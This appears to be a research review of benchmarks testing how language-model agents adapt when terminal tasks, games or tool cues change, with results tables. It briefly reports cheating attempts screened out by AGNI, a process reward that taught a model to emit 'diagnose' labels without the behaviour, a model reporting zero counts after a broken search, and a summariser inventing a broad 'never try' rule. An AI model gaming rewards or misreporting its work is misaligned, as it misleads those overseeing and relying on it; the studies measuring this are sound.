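*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents that type commands into a Linux terminal. Its pipeline, AGNI, uses GPT-5.5 to alter existing tasks. GPT-5.5 first attempts a task eight times. If it succeeds at least once, it searches its attempts for assumptions that the instructions don't guarantee, such as that a folder is writable. It then makes one of these assumptions false by changing the environment, without changing the instructions or the success test.

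AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original reference solution fails on it and a revised solution works. GPT-5.5 must also solve the task in at least one of eight new attempts, and AGNI rejects the task if GPT-5.5 tries to cheat in any of them.

One task is to start a server in the background, for which agents usually use the command nohup. AGNI introduced a hidden rule change by installing a script that intercepts nohup and prevents it from launching the server, though the server still starts without nohup. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, identified nohup as the obstacle and stopped using it. In another, it kept trying commands with nohup and never got the server running.

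Another change stores log files in a different text encoding, so the usual search finds none of the words it should count. This resembles a visual change because the records themselves stay the same. In one run, GPT-5.5 repeated the search and reported counts of zero. In another run, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, decoded them and counted the words correctly.

The researchers tested seven models on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections, with five attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on the original tasks, then on the altered ones:

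| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97 → 75 | 93 → 72 | 89 → 80 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 93 → 75 | 84 → 58 | 74 → 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89 → 74 | 70 → 49 | 66 → 54 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95 → 62 | 65 → 40 | 76 → 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79 → 29 | 53 → 18 | 28 → 13 |
| Grok-4.20 | 72 → 36 | 48 → 17 | 40 → 17 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 65 → 24 | 32 → 10 | 21 → 7 |
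| Average | 84 → 53 | 64 → 38 | 56 → 40 |

Skill on the original tasks did not reliably predict adaptation. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but 12 to 13 points lower on the changed ones. GPT-5.5's scores are probably inflated, because the test contains only tasks that it had already solved at least once in both versions.

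Singh and colleagues also ran the altered Endless Terminals tasks with a sentence in the instructions stating what had changed. This recovered 72 per cent of the lost performance on average, so most of the loss came from agents having to discover the change themselves. The rest came from tasks that agents failed even when told about the change.

### Between noticing and revising

To find where agents got stuck, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the attempts on Endless Terminals. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong in 81 and 80 per cent of attempts, respectively. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 79 per cent of attempts and successfully revised its method in 78 per cent, compared with 55 and 47 per cent for Grok-4.20.

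Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 41 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-5.5. When Grok-4.20 found a working revision without first diagnosing the problem, it completed the task 20 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent after a diagnosis.

These labels depend partly on what a model writes about its reasoning. GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 in a non-reasoning mode, which may exaggerate the difference between them. Reasoning settings can't explain all the differences in adaptation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran with reasoning off and adapted well. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks from 42 to 62 per cent, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

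### Practising on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on 8,000 environments per version. The table shows its success on Endless Terminals tasks that it had not trained on:

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No post-training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half original, half altered, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
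| Original and altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| Same pairs, naming the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% |
| Same, with rewards for exploring, checking and finishing | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Same, with rewards for exploring after a diagnosis | 53.9% | 25.1% |

Ordinary training made the model better at the original tasks but raised its score on altered ones by only 4 points. Replacing half the training tasks with altered versions raised that score by another 16 to 18 points without reducing performance on the original tasks. Requiring the model to label each command as, for example, an inspection, a diagnosis or a revision helped further.

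Rewarding the process itself added less than a point at best. One such reward, for exploring after a diagnosis, taught the model to produce the labels "diagnose" and "revise" more reliably than the useful behaviour they were supposed to describe. It raised the share of failures that the model soon followed with a command carrying one of these labels from 32 to 88 per cent. But the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17 to 41 per cent, and the model solved fewer tasks.

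The gains from altered tasks may also be narrower than they look, because AGNI generated both the training and test changes. On the harder TB-Lite tasks, training on matching pairs raised success under altered conditions only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent.

### Games where stealing lunch earns a promotion

Each AGNI attempt starts with no memory of earlier ones. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) instead measures how much agents improve when they play the same game repeatedly. Its 20 text games have hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion, but hard work doesn't.

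Agents play most games five times and the five hardest games ten times, with no change to the model's weights. Scores are percentages of a reference score for each game, and the improvement is the average of the last two or three plays minus the average of the first two or three. These results all come from one harness, OpenCode:

| Model | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
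| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 |
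| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

All eleven models improved. A separate comparison confirms that memory was responsible. Without memory of earlier games, Kimi K3 improved by only 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5 got 5.1 points worse. With access to complete transcripts of those games, Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points and Claude Opus 5 by 11.4.

With Kimi K3, full transcripts matched or beat four methods that condense experience into lessons or strategies. With Opus 5, the results were mixed. A summary can turn a little evidence into a firm rule. In GemForge, a game about combining gems, one agent saw a single combination fail, and its summarising software then wrote an instruction never to try a class of combinations, most of them untested.

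In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between plays while the rules stay the same. In one of these games, the player chooses dishes that a king will accept. In one run, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others. Over ten plays, Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per play when the characters, objects and layout stayed the same, but by 2.2 when they changed. Claude Opus 5's rate of improvement fell less, from 4.1 to 3.5 points per play.

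Li and colleagues emphasise that the best human player of each game averaged 84.3, above every agent. Those players were each picked after the fact as the best of 21 to 30 people. The average participant's best score was 43.6, and ten of the eleven models scored higher.

The games contradict what a model learned in pretraining, but their rules don't change between plays. *EvoBelief* (2026) studies rules that do change, using an agent that stores its beliefs as explicit rules and tests them by experiment. After a rule changed without notice, the agent performed about as well as a comparison agent for the first few episodes, then did better once it had confirmed the new rule. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) changed which of several equivalent tools was reliable without telling the models. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others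 kept varying their choices.

### When the same puzzles become text

A more direct test of abstraction is to give one model similar games in two formats. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of grid-based puzzle games that come without instructions. At the benchmark's release in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 per cent. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public games using short strings of text instead of grids. Without being told the rules, the same model beat every level in a median of 24 steps, compared with 23 for people.

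Finding the rules was evidently not the main obstacle in those five games. The comparison is loose because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial and the text versions could not reproduce them exactly.

Newer models also do well on the grids. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, lists November 2026 scores of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.1 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 for Claude Fable 5.2. The strongest model in the AGNI tests, GPT-5.5, dates from April, so the AGNI results probably understate what current models can do.

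### Searching the web because of a tag

Text can also contain distractions. In *Spurious Tool Use* (September 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running code. In each experiment they added an irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a web-index label, to the factual questions. They then put the cue on maths problems.

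On a set of school maths problems, the agent searched the web 0.9 per cent of the time without the tag and 40.1 per cent with it. Like the Pong agents that steered by the opponent's paddle, it had learned a shortcut. But an agent can ignore a useless search result and still answer correctly, so the habit may not show up in its accuracy. On a harder set of maths problems, the same tag raised the search rate from 2.7 to 22.6 per cent, but accuracy fell only from 54.0 to 53.4 per cent.

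The habit depended on the cue being a strong predictor. When the cue was instead an instruction about formatting the answer, the habit appeared if the instruction matched the search tool in at least 80 per cent of training examples and almost vanished at 70 per cent.

Adding programming cues to the maths problems in training did not produce a similar habit of running code. Yang and colleagues point out that the agent's accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but hardly moved on maths. An agent may have to learn to use a tool well before a cue can trigger its use. The meaning of the cue also matters, since programming cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

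To remove the habit, the researchers had GPT-5 Nano judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The cue then changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on the maths problems did not fall substantially. These tests used problems that never require a search, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when it needed to. Each result comes from a single training run of 30 steps.

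Adding irrelevant text during training can also help, much as image augmentation helps agents that learn from pixels. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a simulated online shop and tested it on household tasks. Its success rate was 17.0 per cent after ordinary training and 25.8 per cent when half the training episodes contained distracting text.

### Why the Atari results don't carry over directly

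A pixel agent has learned only from the game it trained on, whereas a language model has been trained on text about thousands of programs before it attempts its first task. If the `nohup` command fails, the model may already have learned several alternatives. But this prior knowledge can also mislead it. In *EvoBelief*, an agent that relied on prior knowledge did well where the environment mostly matched that knowledge and failed where one hidden rule contradicted it.

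A terminal agent can also reread its earlier commands and their errors, while the standard Atari agent has almost no memory. AGNI therefore measures adaptation, and its scores are more comparable to those of meta-learning agents than to the zero-shot Atari scores. The harness affects how well a model uses that memory. In Learn2Play Bench, Claude Opus 5 averaged 53.8 with OpenCode and 62.3 with Claude Code.

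Terminal tasks are also far more varied than Atari games, and often have many solutions. AGNI selects changes that break a known solution, so a lower score on the changed tasks is weaker evidence that an agent relied on a shortcut than failure on a simplified Atari game is.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule change closer to a simplification. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use a set of tools, then offered it a new tool that replaced several steps. The version trained with reinforcement learning used the new tool instead of repeating the old sequence. It also coped fairly well when a familiar tool multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0.5. But its accuracy fell sharply when two tools had to be used in the opposite order, even though the documentation stated the new order.
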